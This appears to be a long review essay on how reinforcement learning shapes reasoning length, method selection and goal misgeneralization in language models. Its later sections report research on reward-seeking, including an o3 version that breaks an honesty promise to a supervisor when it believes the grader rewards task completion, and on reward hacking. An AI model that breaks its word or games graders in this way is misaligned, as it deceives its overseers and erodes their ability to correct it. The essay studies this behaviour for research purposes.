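Developers often leave out problems that a model always solves, because they provide no training signal for GRPO. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that this leaves mostly problems with long solutions, so the model comes to associate length with reward. They kept extra moderately easy problems in the training set of a Qwen3 model, and its solutions became nearly half as long with no loss of accuracy on AIME 2025. However, training limited answers to 16,000 tokens, and more than 15% reached that limit at the start. Answers cut off at the limit earn no reward, so the limit probably accounts for some of the shortening.

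Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, provide better evidence that habits spread from hard problems to easy ones. They followed a set of questions that a model answered correctly every time from the start. GRPO had no advantages to learn from on these questions, yet the model's answers to them grew longer during training. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems. The model had apparently learned to hesitate on problems where it helped, and carried the habit over to problems where it didn't. Children do something similar when they apply a rule for adding fractions to multiplication, although the model usually wastes effort instead of getting the answer wrong.

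Another proposed cause is that the usual reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this may be the root of overthinking, citing a small Qwen3 model that used 853 tokens to decide whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. But the lack of a penalty is a better explanation for why the growth doesn't stop than for why it starts.

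### Rewarding short answers and long ones

Putting a price on tokens is a direct test. He and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a reward that favoured short answers and, in separate runs, with one that favoured long answers:

$$r_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the answer's length and $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 6,144 tokens.

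At first, the short reward led the model with four billion weights to write less while staying accurate. Later in training, its answers grew longer again. The growth came from wrong answers, since correct ones were still getting shorter, and fewer responses reached a final answer. He and colleagues suspect that constant pressure to shorten had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. GRPO's length term may have contributed, since it weakens the penalty per token on long, incorrect responses. Repeating the run without that term would show whether it did.

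The other two models behaved differently. The eight-billion-weight model kept its answers short, with only a slight rebound. The 1.7-billion-weight model's answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps, and its accuracy fell sharply. This is less surprising given the size of the penalty. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem in 4,000 tokens can expect a reward of 0.50 − 0.65, or −0.15, so it does better by immediately giving a wrong answer, which earns about zero.

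The long reward quickly pushed responses towards the length limit in all three models. In the smallest and largest models, the share of responses that reached a final answer fell to between 35% and 40%. The models were no more accurate when they did answer, and much of the added text was repetition. Asked for the ratio of a room's length to its perimeter, one model calculated the perimeter as 60, wrote "wait" and repeated the same calculation.

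After training with the short reward shortened a model's answers, the model became more accurate on many problems it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. At least some of its extra reasoning on those problems had therefore been lowering its accuracy, a possibility that measurements of finished models had left open. The training may have improved the model in other ways too, but accuracy changed little on problems it had nearly always or almost never solved.

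Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, went further and rewarded models only for short responses, without checking their answers. The average accuracy of a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% it reached when trained on correctness. Before training, the model scored 67.9% on MATH500 in this study but 88.1% in He and colleagues' tests, which suggests that many of its answers hit a length limit before they finished. A Llama model collapsed at once under the same reward. Every run without a correctness check eventually collapsed, so the researchers had to stop each one at its best point.

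### Letting the sampled answers decide

He and colleagues concluded that neither reward suits every problem. Their remedy, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), chooses between them separately for each question:

1. Sample a group of answers and check them.
2. Sort the answers by length and split them into a shorter half and a longer half.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two halves.
4. Use the short reward if the shorter half is more accurate, the long reward if the longer half is, and plain correctness if they tie.
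5. Calculate the advantages and update the model as usual in GRPO.

The table works through an invented group of eight answers, with a limit of 6,000 tokens to keep the numbers round.

| Length | Correct? | CARE reward | CARE advantage | Plain GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Yes | 0.90 | +1.18 | +1 |
| 900 | No | −0.15 | −0.37 | −1 |
| 1,200 | Yes | 0.80 | +1.03 | +1 |
| 1,500 | Yes | 0.75 | +0.96 | +1 |
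| 2,400 | No | −0.40 | −0.74 | −1 |
| 3,000 | Yes | 0.50 | +0.59 | +1 |
| 4,200 | No | −0.70 | −1.18 | −1 |
| 5,400 | No | −0.90 | −1.48 | −1 |

Of the shorter half of the answers, 75% are correct, compared with 25% of the longer half, so CARE subtracts the length. The correct answer of 600 tokens now gets twice the boost of the correct answer of 3,000 tokens, and the longest wrong answer gets four times the penalty of the shortest wrong answer.

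He and colleagues trained on MATH and tested the models on MATH500 and three recent competitions. The table gives average accuracy and length over the four tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

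The paper's headline figures are an accuracy gain of up to 4 points over GRPO and up to 37% fewer tokens than the base model. The 4-point gain came from the smallest model on one competition, HMMT 2026, where accuracy rose from 17.6% to 21.8%. When He and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, the average gain was about 2 points. They did not repeat the training, so another training run might give a different result.

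Most of the reduction in tokens came from ordinary GRPO, which shortened the four-billion-parameter model's answers by 30% without an explicit reward for length. But the training still favored short answers indirectly, because answers longer than 6,144 tokens could not earn a reward.

CARE's choice of direction can also be noisy. If an odd number of answers are correct, the shorter and longer halves cannot tie, so the method always rewards or penalizes length. On a question that the model solves once in 16 attempts, the direction depends on whether that one success was long or short. He and colleagues found that when the full set of 16 answers gave a direction, eight of them gave the same one only about three-quarters of the time.

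### Fixed length penalties

The simplest way to control length is to give no reward to answers longer than a set cutoff. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared cutoffs with two other penalties after 800 training steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Cutoff at 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
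| Cutoff at 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
| Penalty relative to the group (strength 0.2) | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| Multiplied penalty | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The 4,000-token cutoff reduced token use on MATH500 by three-quarters with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the harder AIME problems. Arora and Zanette's group-relative penalty lowers the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same question. It preserved accuracy on AIME but lowered it by almost 27 points on MATH500. This result may depend on the settings, since Nohara and colleagues tested a version of the same penalty and found that accuracy was often best at a medium strength.

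Li and colleagues devised the multiplied penalty, which multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + αL/*m*), where L is the answer's length and *m* is the group's average length. With α = 0.25, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, and one twice as long gets 0.67. A wrong answer gets zero at any length, so a model can't increase its reward by giving short wrong answers, as it can under He and colleagues' short reward.

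Cutoffs can also shorten answers more than developers intend. In *DLER* (2025), a model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000, because easy questions with short answers came to dominate its training.

### Penalties scaled by difficulty

A fixed cutoff treats an olympiad problem like a primary-school sum. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) tries to correct this by charging more for tokens on problems the model usually solves:

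$$r = y - \beta L \max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here *a* is the share of the *G* sampled answers that are correct, and β sets the overall strength of the penalty. With 16 answers, the penalty per token is 15 times as large on a question with 15 correct answers as on a question with one.

Two independent groups have tested ALP. Nohara and colleagues trained three models at several penalty strengths. On AIME 2024, the best setting for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. On AIME 2025, the same model did better the longer its answers were. For a smaller Qwen3 model, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP setting. Researchers therefore have to find the right strength for each model by trial. One run also became unstable and failed, but succeeded when restarted.

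In He and colleagues' comparison, ALP barely differed from GRPO. ALP's average accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher, and its answers were slightly shorter in the two larger models but 9% longer in the smallest.

Nohara and colleagues also found that the best length of reasoning depends on how people use the answers. As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer to a question was correct more often, but individual answers varied more. Someone who samples many answers and picks the most common one may therefore want longer reasoning than someone who asks once.

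Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, went further than ALP by rewarding longer answers on hard problems. They had noticed that models wrote less on problems they never solved than on those they solved occasionally, much as Shojaee and colleagues found with large puzzles. Their method produced answers 12% shorter than GRPO's and raised accuracy by 1.85%. This doesn't show whether longer answers to hard problems helped, since the method also shortened answers to easy ones. When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and He and colleagues' long reward shows that a model can earn such a reward by repeating itself. Xia and colleagues limit this risk by withholding the bonus from very long answers.

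### Choosing whether to reason at all

A third approach trains a model to decide whether to answer at once or reason first. This is close to the choice between recalling and counting in Siegler and Shrager's simulation. Wu and colleagues independently tested one such method, AdaptThink, by running its released models under the same conditions as the models they were trained from.

| Test | 1.5 billion weights, original | AdaptThink | 7 billion weights, original | AdaptThink |
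|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.0%, 5,483 tokens | 82.5%, 1,964 | 92.2%, 4,026 tokens | 91.0%, 2,008 |
| AMC | 64.1%, 10,316 | 63.0%, 3,710 | 82.5%, 7,668 | 81.5%, 5,177 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0%, 15,498 | 30.9%, 7,917 | 55.1%, 13,088 | 55.2%, 10,393 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.5%, 15,604 | 23.3%, 8,166 | 39.9%, 14,240 | 38.3%, 11,723 |

On MATH500, the easiest test, AdaptThink cut token use by half to two-thirds and lowered the score by about one point. On the AIME tests, the larger model cut token use by only about a fifth, presumably because it chose to reason more often. Deciding whether to start reasoning does not determine when to stop, so a model can still overthink every problem it chooses to reason about.

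These averages don't measure how well the models choose. Researchers would need a version of the choice/no-choice method to measure that, in which the model also had to answer each question both ways.

### How the methods compare with rational metareasoning

A reward for correctness minus a fixed penalty per token has the same form as the value that Lieder and Griffiths assign to a strategy. In principle, a model trained on it could learn to stop when the expected gain from further reasoning falls below the penalty for it, without anyone telling it which problems are hard. The short reward used by He and colleagues has this form, but its penalty is so large that another 614 tokens would be worth writing only if they raised the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points.

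GRPO also distorts the price. Suppose all the answers to a question are correct and each has a reward of 1 − λL, where λ is the price of a token. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda L_i) - (1-\lambda \bar{L})}{\lambda\,\operatorname{std}(L)} = -\frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\operatorname{std}(L)}$$

On questions that the model always solves, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out the size of the length penalty, so a tiny penalty pushes as hard towards brevity as a large one. This may help to explain why easy questions can drive answers too short. Removing the division, as Liu and colleagues did, would make the push depend on the size of the penalty again, as intended.

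A cutoff doesn't account for the expected gain from more reasoning or the computation it uses, since it penalizes no tokens before the limit. Scaling the penalty by difficulty changes the penalty per token, but problems differ in how much the model can expect to gain from more reasoning. ALP therefore penalizes tokens least on problems the model almost never solves, where He and colleagues found that length made little difference. A model using metareasoning would stop early on those problems.

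CARE comes closer because it checks for signs that longer answers do better. But it compares only which half is more accurate, not by how much, so it will favor using thousands of extra tokens for a small improvement. When He and colleagues weighted the length reward by the size of the difference, average accuracy fell slightly and answers grew longer. Because the two halves tie on questions that a model always gets right, CARE also has no direct effect on those questions, where metareasoning would save the most.

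With AdaptThink, the model decides only once whether to reason at length, before it has made any progress on the problem. None of these methods trains a model to estimate, partway through a solution, how much another thousand tokens would help.

### Effort settings in released models

Some developers let users partly decide how much a model reasons. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Shojaee and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has a setting for reasoning effort. Bounhar and colleagues filtered their training problems using labels that GPT-5 mini had produced at "minimal" effort.

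A user who applies one effort setting to a whole batch of questions can't match the effort to each question. But the user knows how serious a delay or a mistake would be, which the model usually doesn't. The model may be better able to judge whether more reasoning would help with a particular question. In metareasoning terms, it would be sensible for the user to set the penalty for each token and for the model to decide when to stop.

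## Selection errors and misgeneralization in trained models

A model can reason for a sensible length of time and still fail. It may make a mistake while carrying out a good method, use a method that doesn't suit the problem, or competently do something nobody wanted.

| Failure | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | A model has to find the number that gives 9 (modulo 11) after adding 3 and multiplying by 4. It rightly works backwards but calculates 9 × 3 as 28, so it answers 3 instead of 2. | A step in the calculation |
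| Selection error | A child works out 3/5 × 4/5 and gets 12/5. | The method, which belongs to addition |
| Goal misgeneralization | A game-playing program runs past the coin that its developers wanted it to collect and stops at the end of the level. | The aim |

The child's 12/5 is a misgeneralization as well as a selection error, because she extends a rule that worked on the problems she practised. It is not goal misgeneralization, because she still wants the product of the two fractions. In goal misgeneralization, the learner keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal, which coincided with the intended one throughout training.

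### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent (a program that learns which actions to take) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

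In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent could still reach the end of the level, but it often missed the coin.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. They stress that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but in the training levels an agent that went for the right-hand wall would have received the same reward as one that went for the coin.

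More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training, and agents that had seen it move more often were less likely to run past it. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Varying the coin's position is the same remedy as balancing children's fraction problems.

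Later researchers have tried to fix the failure without moving the coin during rewarded practice. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized to the intended goal after it first practised with the coin always at the end, then kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there. This problem is easier than the original one because the agent could also learn from the new levels. The paper notes that coin counts can be a misleading measure of success, because an ordinary agent may pick up a few more coins just by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

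Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for more general patterns by training agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as one driver of how the agents generalised. Equal denominators in a fraction problem are one such feature.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

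Researchers can look for selection errors in language models as Luchins did with the jars of 28, 76 and 3 units, by changing a familiar problem so that the usual method fails. MATH-Perturb (2025) does this with mathematics problems. Related studies of "reasoning rigidity" test whether models stick to a familiar way of reasoning when a problem requires a different one.

Here is an invented example of such a test. A standard exercise is to find the smallest value of *x* + 4/*x* when *x* is positive. The usual method is to set *x* equal to 4/*x*, which gives *x* = 2 and a smallest value of 4. If *x* must also be at least 3, the smallest value is 13/3, at *x* = 3, because the expression increases as *x* rises above 2. A model that still answers 4 has used the old method on a problem it doesn't fit, while one that answers 14/3 has probably chosen the right method and made a slip.

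A fall in accuracy on altered problems is not enough to show selection errors, because the altered problems may be harder, with more steps to get wrong. Researchers can check how many of the wrong answers match those the old method would give. They can also tell the model which method to use, as in the choice/no-choice experiments with children. If its accuracy recovers, the model's main problem was choosing the method.

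The newest models are inconsistent on close variants of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but this provides little evidence about how they select methods, because the variants didn't necessarily require a different method.

Cheng and colleagues' trained model had almost stopped using an efficient method on one programming problem. This is closer to a selection error, but one problem isn't enough to tell how common such errors are.

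### Puzzles that improved mathematics

Models can also carry good choices from training over to new problems. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and then tested it on competition mathematics. Neither the worked solutions nor the reinforcement learning used in training included mathematics problems.

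The model first imitated correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model. Maniparambil and colleagues then compared two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only progress on the puzzle, while the other added a bonus for correct solutions the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. A small classifier labelled each passage of the traces by its role, such as calculating, checking, trying out a hypothesis or backtracking.

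| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard problems solved within 32 attempts | Hypotheses per trace | Backtracks per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% | almost none | almost none |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 23% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus instead | 36% | closer to 2.0 | closer to 0.41 |

Deciding to test a hypothesis, or to backtrack and try something else, is strategy selection within a trace. The model learned both moves on puzzles and then used them on mathematics, where it had hardly ever done so before. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them rarer again but about doubled the length of the runs of calculating and checking. Maniparambil and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems and found that this training usually improved how well the model carried out an approach,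 not which approaches it tried. The bonus brought both moves back, and they were especially common on the problems that only the version with the bonus could solve.

The evidence that transfer occurred is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. The model's mathematical knowledge came from earlier training, so training on the puzzles can only have improved how the model uses it. Some of the gain also came from imitating a stronger model, whose way of reasoning may come largely from mathematics. The test has 100 problems, so each step in the table is a gain of six or seven problems. But a total rise of 20 points without any practice in mathematics is hard to attribute to chance.

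Training on mathematics, by contrast, made Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model worse at using software tools and following instructions. One reason may be that backtracking is useful in both puzzles and mathematics, whereas a habit learned from mathematics may be useless or harmful when a model has to issue one correct command.

### The case for a shared mechanism

Selection errors and goal misgeneralization could have the same origin. Training strengthens whatever accompanied success. If an accidental feature nearly always accompanies success during practice, the learner may come to rely on it and will then make errors when the feature no longer accompanies success. For example, equal denominators accompanied the addition rule in textbooks, and the coin was at the right-hand wall in CoinRun's training levels.

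The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives this idea a precise form. It describes how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. Leaving out a second term for changes that don't come from selection, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where *z* is the trait, *w* is how strongly selection favours each individual, and the bars stand for averages.

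Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and an incidental habit appears in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If the model trains only on its right answers, the habit's share rises from 60% to 80%. This increase of 20 percentage points equals the covariance between being right and having the habit (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10) divided by the average success rate (0.50). The habit becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it and it may not have helped produce the right answers.

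*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows, using a simple simulated policy and GRPO, that training can change how common a trait is even when the trait doesn't affect the reward. The reward depended only on an action's quality, which was correlated with the trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Its frequency couldn't change if none of the available actions had it.

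The next step is to explain how something learned on one problem affects another. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the probability of strategy *s* on a new problem *x′* at time *t* during training is

$$\pi_t(s \mid x') \propto \pi_0(s \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(s \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

where π₀ stands for the probabilities before training and *c* for the overlap in features between the new problem and training problem $x_i$.

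For example, suppose a learner initially keeps the denominator on 20% of problems and does something else on 80%. Practice in adding fractions with equal denominators reverses these rates on addition problems, so keeping the denominator becomes four times as common and the alternative a quarter as common. If multiplying fractions with equal denominators has an overlap of 0.5 with the practised problems, the factors of 4 and 1/4 carry over as their square roots, 2 and 1/2. The weights on multiplication become 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4, so the learner now keeps the denominator on half of the multiplication problems, despite having practised none of them.

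In either equation, *z* or *s* could stand for heading towards a wall just as well as for a method of calculation. The same kind of error also occurs in systems that don't act. Højmark and colleagues mention a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

### Why a wrong procedure is not a wrong goal

The objection is that a procedure is only a means to a goal. A child who writes 12/5 wants the right answer, rather than the sum or an answer with a 5 underneath, so she has a reason to change her method if her teacher tells her that 12/5 is wrong. An agent that was really aiming for the wall would have no reason to change anything on learning that it had missed the coin.

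The two failures would also develop differently as the learner becomes more capable. A child who comes to understand multiplication better can then reject 12/5, but a learner with the wrong aim can use new abilities to pursue that aim more effectively.

CoinRun is weaker evidence about goals than its label in the literature suggests. The agent could reach the end of many different levels, which takes more than a fixed sequence of moves, but a procedure like "keep the denominator" could also do this. For example, "go right and avoid whatever ends the game" would produce the same play. To tell whether the agent has a goal or follows a procedure, researchers would need to change what it has to do to reach the end of the level, such as by putting the end on the left, and see whether it adjusts.

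The objection is about what training strengthens, so it doesn't refute the argument for a shared mechanism, which is about how training strengthens it. Both errors probably arise from features that accompanied success during practice, so research on fractions is a reasonable source of predictions about when a model will misgeneralize. It is a much poorer guide to what a model with the wrong goal would do, because such a model could find methods it had never practised.

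### Models that side with the grader

If a model changed its methods after learning that different ones now served the same end, that would be evidence that it had a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of evidence that language models aim to please the grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs.

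A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. A well-known boat in a racing game earned a high score by spinning but had no concept of a reward, so it was hacking without reward-seeking. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking.

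Good behaviour can't distinguish such a model from one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and the developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
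3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

Some of the preferences were about trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't imitate an example.

The method needed documents that described two parties with conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style favoured by European law because it concluded that the leadership must agree. With two conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

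Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
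|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version broke its promise far more often than the early one when the grader seemed to want the task done, but less often when the grader seemed to want honesty. Further training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader seemed to want, rather than simply making the model more dishonest.

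In tests of programming style across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided increasingly with the grader over the run when documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their responses changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This counts against the explanation that later versions just learn more from documents, because then the documents' effect should have grown in both cases.

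The models adopted whichever method they had read that the grader preferred, which looks more like a goal than anything in CoinRun or in children's work with fractions. Even if we call this a general habit of following the grader, it can produce new behaviour in new situations, which is the main reason to care whether something is a goal.

It is less clear how widespread the effect is. Højmark and colleagues tested unreleased versions of o3 on coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the result with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Perhaps Olmo had less training of the relevant kind, or had learned less about how graders work. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks current models are reward-seeking fairly generally. The Olmo result at least shows that reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't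 always have this effect.

### What varied practice can't separate

Moving the coin corrected the agents in CoinRun, and mixing up the problems should help children with fractions. However, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason for caution about making a model's practice as varied as they can. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

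A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over some number of environments. On 10% of attempts, it uses a trick that always succeeds but works only in the current environment. On 1%, it works out what the grader rewards and does that, which also always succeeds.

| Environments | Successes for each local trick | Successes for working out what the grader wants |
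|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

As the number of environments grows, each local trick gets less practice, while the general strategy benefits from all of them. If the model started out using the general strategy on only 0.1% of attempts, the two would be evenly matched at 100 environments instead of 10. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of the same question, finds a similar trade-off. A rarer tendency to seek reward can still win if training is diverse enough, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

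The count leaves out how the shares change during training. It also assumes that a success in one environment strengthens the general strategy everywhere. If what a model learns about graders in programming doesn't carry over to mathematics, varied environments give reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

Variety favours useful general strategies for the same reason. Checking an answer and backtracking also work in many environments, which may be why practice on puzzles helped with mathematics. Varying practice is therefore still good advice for selection errors. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, the trained model became better at programming, though not at everything else.

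Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, so an agent that ran to the wall lost reward. Developers can't separate "do what the grader rewards" from "do what we intend" in the same way, because the grader always determines the reward. A model that follows the grader gets the same reward as one that follows the developers' intent when the two agree, and more when the grader makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that expanding the training distribution may not remove reward-seeking. Penalizing bad behaviour may not remove it either, if the model only learns more precisely what graders penalize.

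Better graders would at least reduce the advantage of following a grader's mistakes. Documents about the grader's preferences shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version deliberately trained to cheat on tests for reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm an occasional faulty check would do.

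Researchers could test the prediction about variety more directly by training copies of one model with equal computation, some on ten environments and some on a thousand. They would then give each copy the same conflicting documents. If the framework is right, the copies with more varied training should follow the grader more often. They might also make fewer selection errors, in which case developers would have to weigh one kind of misgeneralization against another.
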